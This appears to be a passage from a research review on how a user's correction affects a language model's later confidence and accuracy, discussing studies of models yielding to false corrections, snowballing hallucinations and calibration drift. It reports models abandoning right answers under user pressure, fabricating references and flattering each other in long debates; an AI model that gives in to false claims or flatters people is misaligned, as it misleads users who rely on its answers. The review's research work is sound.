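It is unclear why the same model reported near-certainty in one experiment and 28% confidence in the other. The way confidence was requested may explain the difference, since Tran had the model fill in a separate confidence field, while Zhang and colleagues used a prompt from earlier research. The user messages also differed, since Tran's always named a wrong answer. Nobody has varied these two factors separately.

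### Seeing an earlier answer and hearing it contradicted

After a correction, the conversation contains both the model's first answer and the user's objection, which seem to have opposite effects on confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured each effect separately in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

The researchers' main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to improve calibration. They then asked the question again, with the model's first choice either visible or replaced by "xx". The prompt also described advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer matched the model's first choice, differed from it or was hidden. The researchers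 invented this adviser so could choose its answers freely, and they tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

Since the model keeps no memory between turns, hiding the first choice removes it completely. Nobody could do this with a human participant.

The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first choice with the figure that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose the model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks A. Confidence in B should become:

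$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

With no advice and its first choice hidden, the model's confidence almost exactly matched the Bayesian figure, which starts from the model's own initial confidence. When the only difference was that its first choice was visible, its confidence was 0.21 above that figure and it never changed its answer, even though it had no new information about the city. This "overconfidence" is measured against the Bayesian figure, not against the share of answers that were right.

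The model did more than copy the answer it was shown. In a further experiment, it had to pick the even number from a pair, which it always did correctly. The researchers sometimes replaced its visible choice with the wrong one. The model rejected these planted answers 74.5% of the time and changed its own answers only 8.8% of the time.

When the model's first choice was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice had roughly the right effect. In the example above, the model's confidence in B should drop 17 points, from 80% to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave its confidence in B at 37%, so it would switch to A when it should still prefer B. Unless its initial confidence was above 77%, the model usually followed even an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question.

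An ordinary chat is most like the condition in which the model can see its first choice and the adviser disagrees. In that condition, the confidence boost from seeing the choice partly cancelled the overreaction to opposing advice. The model changed its mind 39% of the time, compared with 85% when its choice was hidden, and its final confidence in its first choice was 0.09 too high. When the researchers subtracted the boost, the reaction to opposing advice was still twice as large as it should have been. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also showed both effects.

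These figures all concern the model's original choice. Once a model has written "You're right, it opened in 1934", the conversation also contains the new date in the model's own words. If a model becomes more confident in any answer it can see, whatever its source, it could become too sure of 1934 as well. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment ended with the model's final choice, so it didn't test this.

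### Whether a false correction lasts

A model that adopts a false answer may repeat it for the rest of the conversation or drop it at the next question. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with facts that each model got right when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then pressed a plausible false answer for up to four turns, the last of which appealed to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation. They then tried each follow-up in a separate copy, so that none could influence another.

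| Model | Adopted the false answer | Right when asked again in the same chat | Right when asked in a new chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions on which the model gave in to the user. Llama 3.2 3B and the DeepSeek model gave in about equally often, but Llama rarely returned to the right answer in the same chat, while DeepSeek always did. An experimenter testing how a corrected date affects the answer about the designer should therefore check that the model still gives the new date when asked about the designer.

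The questions in the same chat and the new chat were worded differently, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's concessions. They ended every version with the same question and told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. With the full conversation, Llama answered 16 of the 46 correctly. When they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered 42 correctly. So Llama could still produce the right answer, but the conversation usually prevented it. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to distinguish from chance.

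Heavy pressure accounts for some of Llama's poor result. After ordinary disagreement, it returned to the right answer in 32 of 47 cases. Six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, together did so in 79 of 87 cases, even after the full pressure script. Models repeated the false claim in 70 of 167 cases when the conversation history presented it as fact, compared with 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation.

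In an earlier set of 126 conversations with five models, the researchers asked again with the full conversation history in place. The models gave the right answer 68 times, abstained or hedged 36 times, repeated the false answer 20 times, and gave some other answer twice. They hedged or abstained more often than they repeated the error, which is slight evidence against the idea that conceding makes models hedge less. However, the researchers didn't measure how often the models would have hedged without the concession.

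Starting a new chat worked well here because the models had known the facts beforehand. It doesn't help when the model made the error itself. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 81 questions wrongly twice. Starting a new chat corrected none of those answers, whereas supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them.

A new chat also discards true corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy that asked the question in two new chats whenever the model changed its answer. It kept the result only if the two chats agreed, and otherwise abstained. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of 200 true corrections, it also reduced right answers from 163 to none.

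## Does settling one fact make a model surer of the next?

Once the user has corrected the date of Harnley Bridge, the conversation contains one settled fact. Several researchers have put a true fact, a hint or a verdict into a model's input and then measured the model's confidence in something else, but none of them used a correction that the model had accepted.

Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that giving a model one confirmed fact makes it more confidently wrong about the rest of a question, until further facts remove the problem.

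### One true fact in a three-step question

Lathkar's main questions come from MuSiQue, a public collection of questions that take two to four steps to answer. A three-step question in this style would be "Which river runs through the birthplace of the engineer who designed Harnley Bridge?" The model has to work out who designed the bridge, where that person was born and which river runs through that town. MuSiQue includes the right answer to each step, so an experimenter can give the model any number of them.

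Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 160 three-step questions, along with passages a search system had retrieved for each one. The model answered every question under four conditions, with zero, one, two or all three of the step answers added to the prompt. A program scored how confident each answer sounded, based on how often it hedged and how many names it contained. Lathkar used these scores to calculate one overall score for each condition.

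| True facts supplied | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar's explanation is that a model with no confirmed facts hedges, while a model with one builds on it and fluently fills in the remaining steps from memory. A model with all three facts doesn't need to invent any steps.

If the same thing happened after a correction, accepting the new date would make the model surer of a designer's name it had made up. But the first fact in Lathkar's experiment helps with the later steps. If the model learns that Ruth Calder designed the bridge, it may be able to recall where she was born, so it should often become surer of its final answer. Knowing the opening date wouldn't help it recall the designer in the same way. The model in Lathkar's experiment also hadn't made a claim for anyone to correct.

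### What the score measures

The score is an AUROC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, and it compares two groups of questions. It isn't a rate, but Lathkar's abstract describes the pattern as a rise in the rate of confident wrong answers, and Tran repeats that description when reviewing earlier work.

Lathkar formed the groups by having two systems answer each question. The basic one retrieves passages that resemble the question, and the stronger one searches a graph of linked people, places and things. The first group contains the 99 questions on which the stronger system's answer was closer to the reference answer, and the second contains the remaining 61. The score is the probability that the basic system sounded more confident on a random question from the first group than on a random question from the second. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish the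 groups, and a higher score means that the basic system tends to sound surer on questions where the stronger system did better.

The score therefore doesn't depend on how confident the model is overall. If Claude Sonnet sounded 60% sure of every answer, the score would be 0.5, and if it sounded 95% sure of every answer, the score would still be 0.5. In two of Lathkar's own comparisons, confidence and the score moved in opposite directions. (The rows come from separate runs, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.)

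| What Lathkar added | Confidence where the stronger system did better | Confidence on the other questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 0.88 → 0.61 | 0.87 → 0.52 | 0.575 → 0.702 |
| One true fact | 0.803 → 0.825 | 0.773 → 0.798 | 0.616 → 0.589 |

The score moved in the opposite direction from how confident the answers sounded. It rose with the passages, which made the answers sound much less confident, and fell with the true fact, which made them sound slightly more confident.

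For the question about corrections, the second row is probably more informative than the headline result. It uses a fuller measure of wording, which also includes an answer's length and whether it mentions the people and places in the question. By this measure, one true fact raised confidence by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even this small rise may not be overconfidence, because a fact that settles the first of three steps probably improved some answers. The measure also counts names as a sign of confidence, so an answer could score higher just by repeating the name in the prompt.

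Lathkar describes the basic system's answers to the 61 remaining questions as correct, but the stronger system may have failed to do better on them because both systems' answers were wrong. Across all questions, the basic system averaged only 0.195 out of 1 for word overlap with the reference answers. Even if all of that overlap came from those 61 questions, their average would be only about 0.5.

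Second, Lathkar assigned questions to groups before adding any facts and never reassigned them. If the first fact lets the model correctly answer a question from the group of 99, the model's justified confidence raises the score as if it were a confident error. With all three facts, the prompt contains the answer to the last step, which is also the answer to the whole question. The low score of 0.536 then shows only that the model's answers sounded about equally confident in both groups.

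### Is the rise real?

The score rose by 0.043 when Lathkar added the first fact. By the usual formula, a score like this has a standard error of about 0.045 with 160 questions, whether the groups are equal or split 99 to 61, so the rise is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, but the rise would reach two standard errors only if the two scores were correlated at about 0.88. Lathkar's significance tests don't show whether the rise is more than chance, because they compare each score with 0.5 rather than with the previous score.

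Claude Sonnet's starting score differed between two of Lathkar's runs by about twice the size of the supposed rise. In the main run, it scored 0.702 with no added facts. In the run with added facts, it started at 0.613 on the same 160 questions, or 0.616 on the fuller measure.

If one fact reliably raised the score, the rise should also appear with other models, questions and measures. It mostly doesn't.

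| Model and questions | How Lathkar measured confidence | No facts | One fact | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, three steps | Wording | 0.613 | 0.656 | +0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet, three steps | Fuller wording measure | 0.616 | 0.589 | −0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet, three steps, no passages | Wording | 0.594 | 0.534 | −0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet, two steps | Wording | 0.682 | 0.676 | −0.006 |
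| Claude Sonnet, four steps | Wording | 0.672 | 0.649 | −0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet, two steps, from another collection | Wording | 0.444 | 0.405 | −0.039 |
| Claude Haiku, three steps | Wording | 0.570 | 0.526 | −0.044 |
| Claude Haiku, three steps | Fuller wording measure | 0.614 | 0.662 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three steps | Wording | 0.616 | 0.591 | −0.025 |
| GPT-4o, three steps | Stated confidence out of five | 0.730 | 0.684 | −0.046 |

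The score rose in only two of the ten comparisons. The ten aren't independent, because several use the same questions or rescore the same answers. Still, Claude Haiku's fall on the first measure is as large as Claude Sonnet's rise, and both changes go in the opposite direction on the fuller measure.

Lathkar explains the exceptions by adding conditions. The score fell without retrieved passages, so the effect supposedly needs them. Claude Haiku's score peaked at two facts on the first measure, so weaker models supposedly need more anchoring. Either could be right, but both need to be tested on new questions. A chat about Harnley Bridge in which the assistant doesn't search the web is more like the condition without passages, where one fact lowered the score.

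Lathkar also proposes an "Anchoring Threshold Law", under which the number of facts needed to trigger the effect is the number of steps divided by three, rounded down. That gives zero facts for two-step questions, one for three or four steps, and two for six. For four-step questions, the law predicts a weaker rise, but the score fell. Lathkar hasn't tested six-step questions. The only support for the law is therefore the rise on three-step questions, which it was meant to explain.

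In a further test, Lathkar had GPT-4o answer the three-step questions while a search system retrieved new passages in rounds, and expected the score to spike after the first round. It fell instead, from 0.575 to 0.557, and Lathkar suggests that GPT-4o is less prone to the effect.

The most interesting result in the theory's favour doesn't depend on wording. GPT-4o answered each question three times with some randomness, and Lathkar measured how well the three answers agreed. With one fact, agreement rose by 0.027 in the group of 99 questions and by only 0.003 in the other group. We'd expect this if the fact committed the model to one particular completion. But the larger rise isn't quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069), and a helpful fact could also raise agreement by making more of the answers right.

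### The humility prompt

Lathkar also tried to prevent the effect with a notice at the start of the prompt. The notice gave the number of facts supplied and the number missing, and instructed the model to "express genuine uncertainty" about whatever it couldn't verify. With one fact supplied, the score was 0.656 without the notice and 0.538 with it. Lathkar concludes that prompting can suppress anchored confabulation.

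The two scores come from different models, Claude Sonnet without the notice and GPT-4o with it. In Lathkar's other experiments, GPT-4o scored 0.527 on three-step questions without the notice, and 0.557 after the first round of retrieval. Its 0.538 with the notice is about what we'd expect if the notice did nothing. With two facts, GPT-4o with the notice scored 0.600, slightly higher than Claude Sonnet without it. Lathkar acknowledges the mismatch and plans to repeat the test within one model. Lathkar also argues that the notice would probably help Claude Sonnet even more, but no data supports this yet.

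A prompt that helps one model may not help another. *DoubtBench* (2026) measured how prompts that express doubt about a model's answer affect accuracy. After separating the effect of the doubtful wording from that of a plain request to check the answer, it found that the wording slightly lowered accuracy in Qwen and Llama models, slightly raised it in Phi and Tulu models, and had no clear effect in Mistral.

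With a minimal prompt, doubtful wording raised Qwen's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A plain request to check raised it by 15.0 points, and adding doubtful wording to that request raised it by only another 0.6. Doubtful wording alone barely changed Phi's accuracy, but it added 5.3 points when the prompt also asked for a check. A fair test of Lathkar's notice would therefore run the same model with the notice, without it, and with a prompt that asks the model to check its answer but doesn't mention missing facts.

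### Turns that add nothing

Lathkar's facts all carried some information about the answer, so it is hard to say how much they should have raised confidence. A turn that adds no information avoids this problem, because any rise in confidence after it is unwarranted. Zhang and colleagues included such turns in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, the study of fixed dialogues mentioned earlier.

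The researchers used guessing games in which one model knew a secret city or object and gave hints about it. Four other models read the recorded hints and made a guess after each one. In one game, the hints were that the city was in Asia, inland, tropical and in the southeast of the continent, and the answer was Bogor, Indonesia. In the city game, the models guessed right only 13% to 19% of the time, and the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 49 to 75 percentage points. The models must have been overconfident, because with accuracy that low, they could have been underconfident by at most 19 points on average.

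Confidence generally rose as the models received more hints, as it should when each hint rules out some possibilities, but the rise was often weak. In the city game, the trend in the four models' stated confidence ranged from −0.07 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means that confidence rises at every turn and 0 means no trend.

The researchers then replaced the latest hint with the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes", which carried no information. The table shows the effect on P(True) in the city game.

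| Model | Before | After the empty exchange | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52% | 67% | 81% |

The empty exchange raised the smaller Llama model's confidence as much as a real hint did, and the larger Qwen model's about half as much. This is some of the best evidence that a turn can make a model more confident without giving it any reason to be. An accepted correction could have a similar effect, since it also adds agreement but almost no information about the next answer.

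But the other two models showed no clear rise, and in the object game the empty exchange lowered P(True) by about 4 points on average. Stated confidence barely changed on average in the city game and fell by about 2 points in the object game. The question also stayed the same throughout each game, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a conversation moves from one claim to another.

The results were more sensible when the researchers asked the model whether the hints were sufficient to rule out every other answer, instead of whether its guess was true. The probability of "yes" fell after the empty exchange in seven of the eight combinations of model and game. For Qwen 2.5 72B in the city game, it fell from 65% to 53%, while P(True), the probability the model gave to its guess being true, rose by 15 points after the same exchange.

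The form of a conversation can also affect confidence. When Zhang and colleagues put the same hints into a single summary, the models were about as accurate as they had been with the dialogue. But in the city game, the average P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81% with the dialogue to 52% with the summary, while the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 81% to 88%. A researcher who compared a corrected conversation with a question asked on its own could therefore mistake an effect of the dialogue format for an effect of the correction.

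Extra text about a subject may also make answers less accurate. Tran gave four models a single retrieved sentence for each trivia question. When the sentence contained the answer, it corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after the models were asked to answer again. When it didn't, it corrected at most 16%, and in the worst case it led a model to abandon 70% of its right answers. The corrected date of Harnley Bridge is like a sentence without the answer, because it concerns the right bridge but doesn't name the designer. It could therefore increase overconfidence just by making the next answer less accurate.

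### Verdicts on one item and confidence in the next

Of these studies, only the word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues gave models a verdict on one item, measured their confidence in a different one, and compared the results with the same kind of conversation without verdicts. Each time a model judged whether it had written a word itself, it also rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the conversations, the researchers began the next message by telling the model whether its last judgement was correct.

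The verdicts slightly lowered confidence. It fell more in longer conversations and for words the model had written itself. Accuracy rose from 38% to 57% on the models' own words and fell from 76% to 57% on supplied words. Each kind made up half of the items, so overall accuracy hardly changed, going from about 57.4% to 56.6%. Since confidence fell slightly too, the models didn't become more overconfident on average.

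The verdicts did make confidence less informative. Without them, the models were very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the verdicts reversed this difference. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying who had written each word, but its wrong judgements usually received higher confidence ratings than its right ones (AUROC 0.34, where chance is 0.5).

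These verdicts differ from factual corrections in three ways. The model was often told it was right, and the results don't separate those cases from the ones where it was told it was wrong. The model also never wrote a reply admitting its mistake. Finally, the items were unrelated word pairs, whereas the date and the designer are facts about the same bridge.

### What changes inside the model

How closely two claims are related may make a large difference. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B represents true and false answers internally. They trained a probe to tell the two apart on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed a scripted conversation to the model and applied the same probe to new questions.

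One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model made increasingly strange claims about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body, and eventually described itself as a god. After each conversation, the probe separated true from false answers to general questions about as well as before. On questions about the conversation's topic, its readings reversed, so false answers looked true and true ones false.

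The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% in a fresh chat to 95% after either conversation. On questions about consciousness, accuracy fell from 86% to 36% after the first conversation, and on questions about chakras it fell from 78% to 0% after the second.

The main finding is that a conversation can change how a model treats claims about the conversation's topic while leaving its general knowledge mostly intact. If conceding the date of Harnley Bridge affects other answers, it is therefore more likely to affect answers about the bridge than answers about the speed of sound. But these conversations repeatedly pushed the model towards a false view of the whole topic, a much stronger influence than one corrected date.

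Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. When they replayed a debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. If this view is right, the effect of a correction might depend on whether the model continues as a careful assistant that has made a mistake or as an expert that has now fixed it.

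One of the researchers' additional experiments more closely resembles a model conceding an error. At the end of the chakras conversation, they added a message in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to report any problems with its earlier replies. In the scripted reply, the model criticised those replies for reinforcing misleading ideas. The probe's readings on questions about chakras then moved back towards the truth, though true answers still didn't score above false ones overall.

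To the researchers' surprise, the probe now separated true from false answers to the general questions less clearly, even though the self-criticism had nothing to do with basic science. The model's accuracy barely changed, at 94.8%. Lampinen and colleagues tentatively suggest that criticising one part of its behaviour may make a model less confident in its later answers, which would be the opposite of the carry-over effect.

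This evidence is weak because it comes from one model and one conversation, and the probe doesn't measure confidence directly. A smaller separation could mean that the model was less confident, or only that its activations had shifted in a way the probe wasn't trained to read. The scripted self-criticism also covered a whole conversation of bad answers, which is more reason for doubt than a single wrong date, such as 1931 instead of 1934.

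## Do models grow less reliable in later turns anyway?

The question about who designed Harnley Bridge comes after the question about its date. If models make more errors or sound surer as a conversation goes on, the answer about the designer will be less reliable even without a correction. An experimenter who compared answers before and after a correction could then mistake the effect of the extra turns for an effect of the correction.

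Even an empty exchange can shift a model's measured confidence, as the guessing games showed. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on two games, using five confidence measures, and found a statistically significant change in 18 of 40 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about two. Some of these changes were increases and others were decreases. In the separate study of persuasive messages, Zhang and colleagues define a version of ECE for each turn, because an average for the whole conversation could hide a drift over time.

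### Fabrication over three turns

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fabricate in three-turn conversations. The researchers assembled 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Outside programming, the tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up each source, reading the full text where necessary, to check that it existed and supported the claim. To limit costs, the researchers scored 100 conversations in each of the three non-programming subjects and up to five claims per reply.

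Claude Opus 4.5 had an average failure rate across the four subjects of 60% without web search and 30% with it. The rate rose as conversations went on in law, medicine and research, but fell in programming.

Fan and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because models condition on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first replies to research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), and DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated 16 of 433 (about 4%).

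These repeats probably explain only a small part of the later errors. If each of the two later turns contained as many wrong references as the first, GPT-5.2 would have produced about 330 of them, and 10% to 20% would be repeats. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share would be 2% to 4%. The explanation could still be right if old errors make new ones more likely, but the researchers didn't run a controlled test of that.

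The follow-up questions may simply have become harder. In programming, Fan and colleagues noticed that conversations narrowed from building something to fixing a single function, which left the model less room to invent things. In law or medicine, a narrower question may instead require a more obscure fact. This could matter because, in the researchers' short-answer test on artworks and research papers, models were less likely to abstain when the item was real but little known, as a minor bridge would be, than when it didn't exist.

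The benchmark also can't show whether models hedge less in later turns, because the program that extracted claims had instructions to skip hedged statements. If a model started hedging half its claims in the third turn, the judge would score only the unhedged half.

### The same question, asked alone and at the end of a conversation

An experimenter can rule out harder questions as the explanation by asking the same question with and without a conversation before it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *KnowMT-Bench* with 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. Each model answered each question both on its own and as the last question of a conversation with two to five turns, in which the model had written all the earlier answers. One conversation begins with the history of vehicle tax in the United Kingdom, moves on to current policy, and ends by asking which two extra documents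 a driver needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland.

The researchers' software split each answer into statements and compared them with a reference answer. The factual score rises when an answer covers facts in the reference and falls when it includes statements the reference doesn't support. The hallucination score measures contradictions between the answer and the reference. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the 13 models.

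| Model | Factual score, alone | Factual score, in conversation | Hallucination score, alone | Hallucination score, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 28.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 | 27.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The conversation lowered the factual score for 12 of the 13 models and raised the hallucination score for 11. Many of the changes were small, and the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the study, barely changed. The drift may be shrinking as models improve, but one model isn't much evidence for a trend.

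Much of the fall in the factual score comes from longer, less focused answers. Eight of the 13 models covered more of the reference facts in conversation than when asked the question on its own. But the reference supported a smaller share of the statements from all 13. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, and others may be fabrications that the hallucination score misses because it counts only statements that contradict the reference. If the reference answer about Harnley Bridge didn't mention a designer, for example, the invented Thomas Ellery wouldn't count as a hallucination.

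Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat format separately from the content of the conversation. They pasted all the earlier turns and the final question into one long prompt and had the model answer again. Its answers became more concise and contained more correct facts, but also more hallucinations. The researchers conclude that the multi-turn format makes the model "more cautious and verbose". They didn't measure confidence directly, but the result is some evidence that a chat format doesn't in itself make models bolder.

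### How one error leads to another

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that a model's errors lead to further errors. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a large number is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work, and then had to justify the answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 isn't prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

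When the researchers asked about such false claims in a new chat, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT recognised 67%, so ignorance can't explain most of them. The researchers hypothesise that models learn to continue a text consistently, so a model that starts with a wrong "No" then gives a false reason for it. Asking the models to think step by step prevented most of the wrong answers, though new errors in the reasoning could lead to further errors in the same way. These errors occurred within single replies by models from 2023, so the results don't show that an error in one turn causes errors in the next.

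Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested that directly with a simple adding task. The prompt listed common words, each with a number. At every turn the user gave a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong.

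The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, since the model's own past errors make new errors more likely. They counted a step as right if the model added the right number to the previous total, so an early mistake couldn't lower the later score just by making the total wrong. Length had a separate effect, because the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the beginning even after an error-free history.

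Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason before they answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes. This benefit of reasoning may not extend to facts recalled from memory. In Fan and colleagues' data, reasoning reduced the share of wrong references that GPT-5.2 repeated, from 20% to 13%, but for GPT-5 the share rose from 5% to 9%. A model that reasons can reread a number in its prompt, but without a search tool it often can't check a half-remembered reference.

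### Errors about the same subject do the most harm

Chen and colleagues tested self-conditioning with 85 factual questions that GPT-4o answered well in isolation. They rewrote the turn before each question in three ways, using true statements about an unrelated subject, false statements about an unrelated subject, and false statements about a related subject. Factual scores fell and hallucinations rose from the first version to the third, and the related errors had by far the largest effect.

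The researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o's original answers contained no contradictions, so its hallucination score could only rise. This exaggerates the harm relative to the original answers but doesn't affect the comparison between the three kinds of text. For Harnley Bridge, the result suggests that a wrong opening date is more likely to lead to a wrong answer about the designer than a wrong answer about something else is.

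No version contained true statements about a related subject, which would be the closest match to a corrected date. A closer experiment used 100 finance questions. The researchers replaced all the earlier answers of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with correct ones that people had written from reliable sources. The model then did better on the final question than it had with its own answers in the conversation, and even better than when it answered the question alone. Correct information earlier in a conversation can therefore make a model more accurate, but these were full answers on the subject, with much more useful information than a date.

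The quality of a model's unedited earlier answers also correlated with the quality of its last answer, at 0.36 for factual scores and 0.25 for hallucination scores. This is weaker evidence, because a model that knows little about a subject will answer both earlier and later questions badly, even if the earlier answers have no influence.

Swapping conversations between models avoids that problem. Qwen-2.5-7B's final answers became more accurate when it continued from GPT-4o's earlier answers. When GPT-4o continued from Qwen's answers, it gave more correct facts but also hallucinated much more.

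### Does confidence change when nobody objects?

These studies measure errors, while *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) examines the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. After the first answer, the user sent four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Harshavardhan expected confidence to rise as each model built on its own earlier answers.

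From the first turn to the fifth, stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini. Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it wouldn't remain so after a simple adjustment for testing three models. On factual questions, the average change was zero for all three models, but their confidence started at roughly 98% to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise.

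The study has serious weaknesses. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the multi-turn conversations, five of each type, and nearly all of Claude's drop came from the five open-ended questions. To measure confidence, the user asked "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?" once per conversation, at a random position. That question doesn't ask for a number, and measuring a change from the first turn to the fifth requires two readings, so it is unclear where the reported changes in confidence came from.

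As a control, Harshavardhan put each question to the models in five separate new chats. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) at each turn of the conversation and in each new chat.

| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, new chats | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
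| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, new chats | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, new chats | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

A model retains nothing from one new chat to the next, so its calibration has no way to improve between them. This is a problem for Harshavardhan's interpretation of the drop across new chats as a natural improvement in calibration that a continuous conversation prevents.

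A change in scoring could produce the same numbers. A third of the questions were open-ended, with no single right answer, yet the study scored every answer as right or wrong. Suppose Gemini was nearly 100% confident throughout and answered all the other questions correctly. If the scoring marked every open-ended answer wrong, the ECE would be about 5/15, or 0.33. If it marked them right or left them out, the ECE would be close to zero. Those are almost exactly the values in Gemini's first and second new chats. The zigzag within each conversation could have a similar cause, so the table is weak evidence of how calibration changes over time.

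### Hedging in long conversations between models

Hedging fell sharply in a study of much longer conversations. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models discuss 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition, for 20 turns each. In the main debates, one model argued for a position and the other against it. A third model then scored every message for several traits.

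| Trait | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging (0 to 1) | 0.387 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with the other model (−1 to 1) | 0.279 | 0.688 |
| Share of argument that was rebuttal (0 to 1) | 0.157 | 0.061 |

The models became more agreeable and hedged less as the conversation went on, which resembles the worry about corrections. But this doesn't show that agreeing made them hedge less. They may also have had less to hedge. By the later turns of one debate about school uniforms, the two models were mostly thanking and praising each other, which requires little hedging.

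No human took part in the study, which probably matters a great deal. Ko and Geiping found that models picked up habits from their partners, including flattery, so two models can reinforce each other's tone over many turns. A user who corrects a date and then asks about the designer gives the model much less to imitate. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the study can't show whether the models became overconfident.

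### What a correction might do to the drift

If a model's own errors make later errors more likely, correcting one could make its next answer more accurate, which would tend to reduce its overconfidence about related claims. Suppose that after an uncorrected error about Harnley Bridge, a model is 90% confident in its claims about the bridge and right about 40% of them. After a correction, its confidence rises to 93% and its accuracy to 50%. Its overconfidence, the gap between the two, has fallen from 50 percentage points to 43.

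How much a correction helps may depend on whether the model treats the old error as an error. Sinha and colleagues removed mistakes from the history altogether, but in a chat the wrong date stays in the model's input, followed by the user's objection and the model's apology. The apology might cancel the error's influence. In Dutta and colleagues' experiment, models repeated a false claim much less often when the history presented it as an unverified quotation rather than as fact. The snowballing study also supports this possibility. It reports that GPT-4 occasionally admitted a mistake and revised its answer, and it suggests training models on examples in which "Sorry, that was incorrect" follows a wrong solution.

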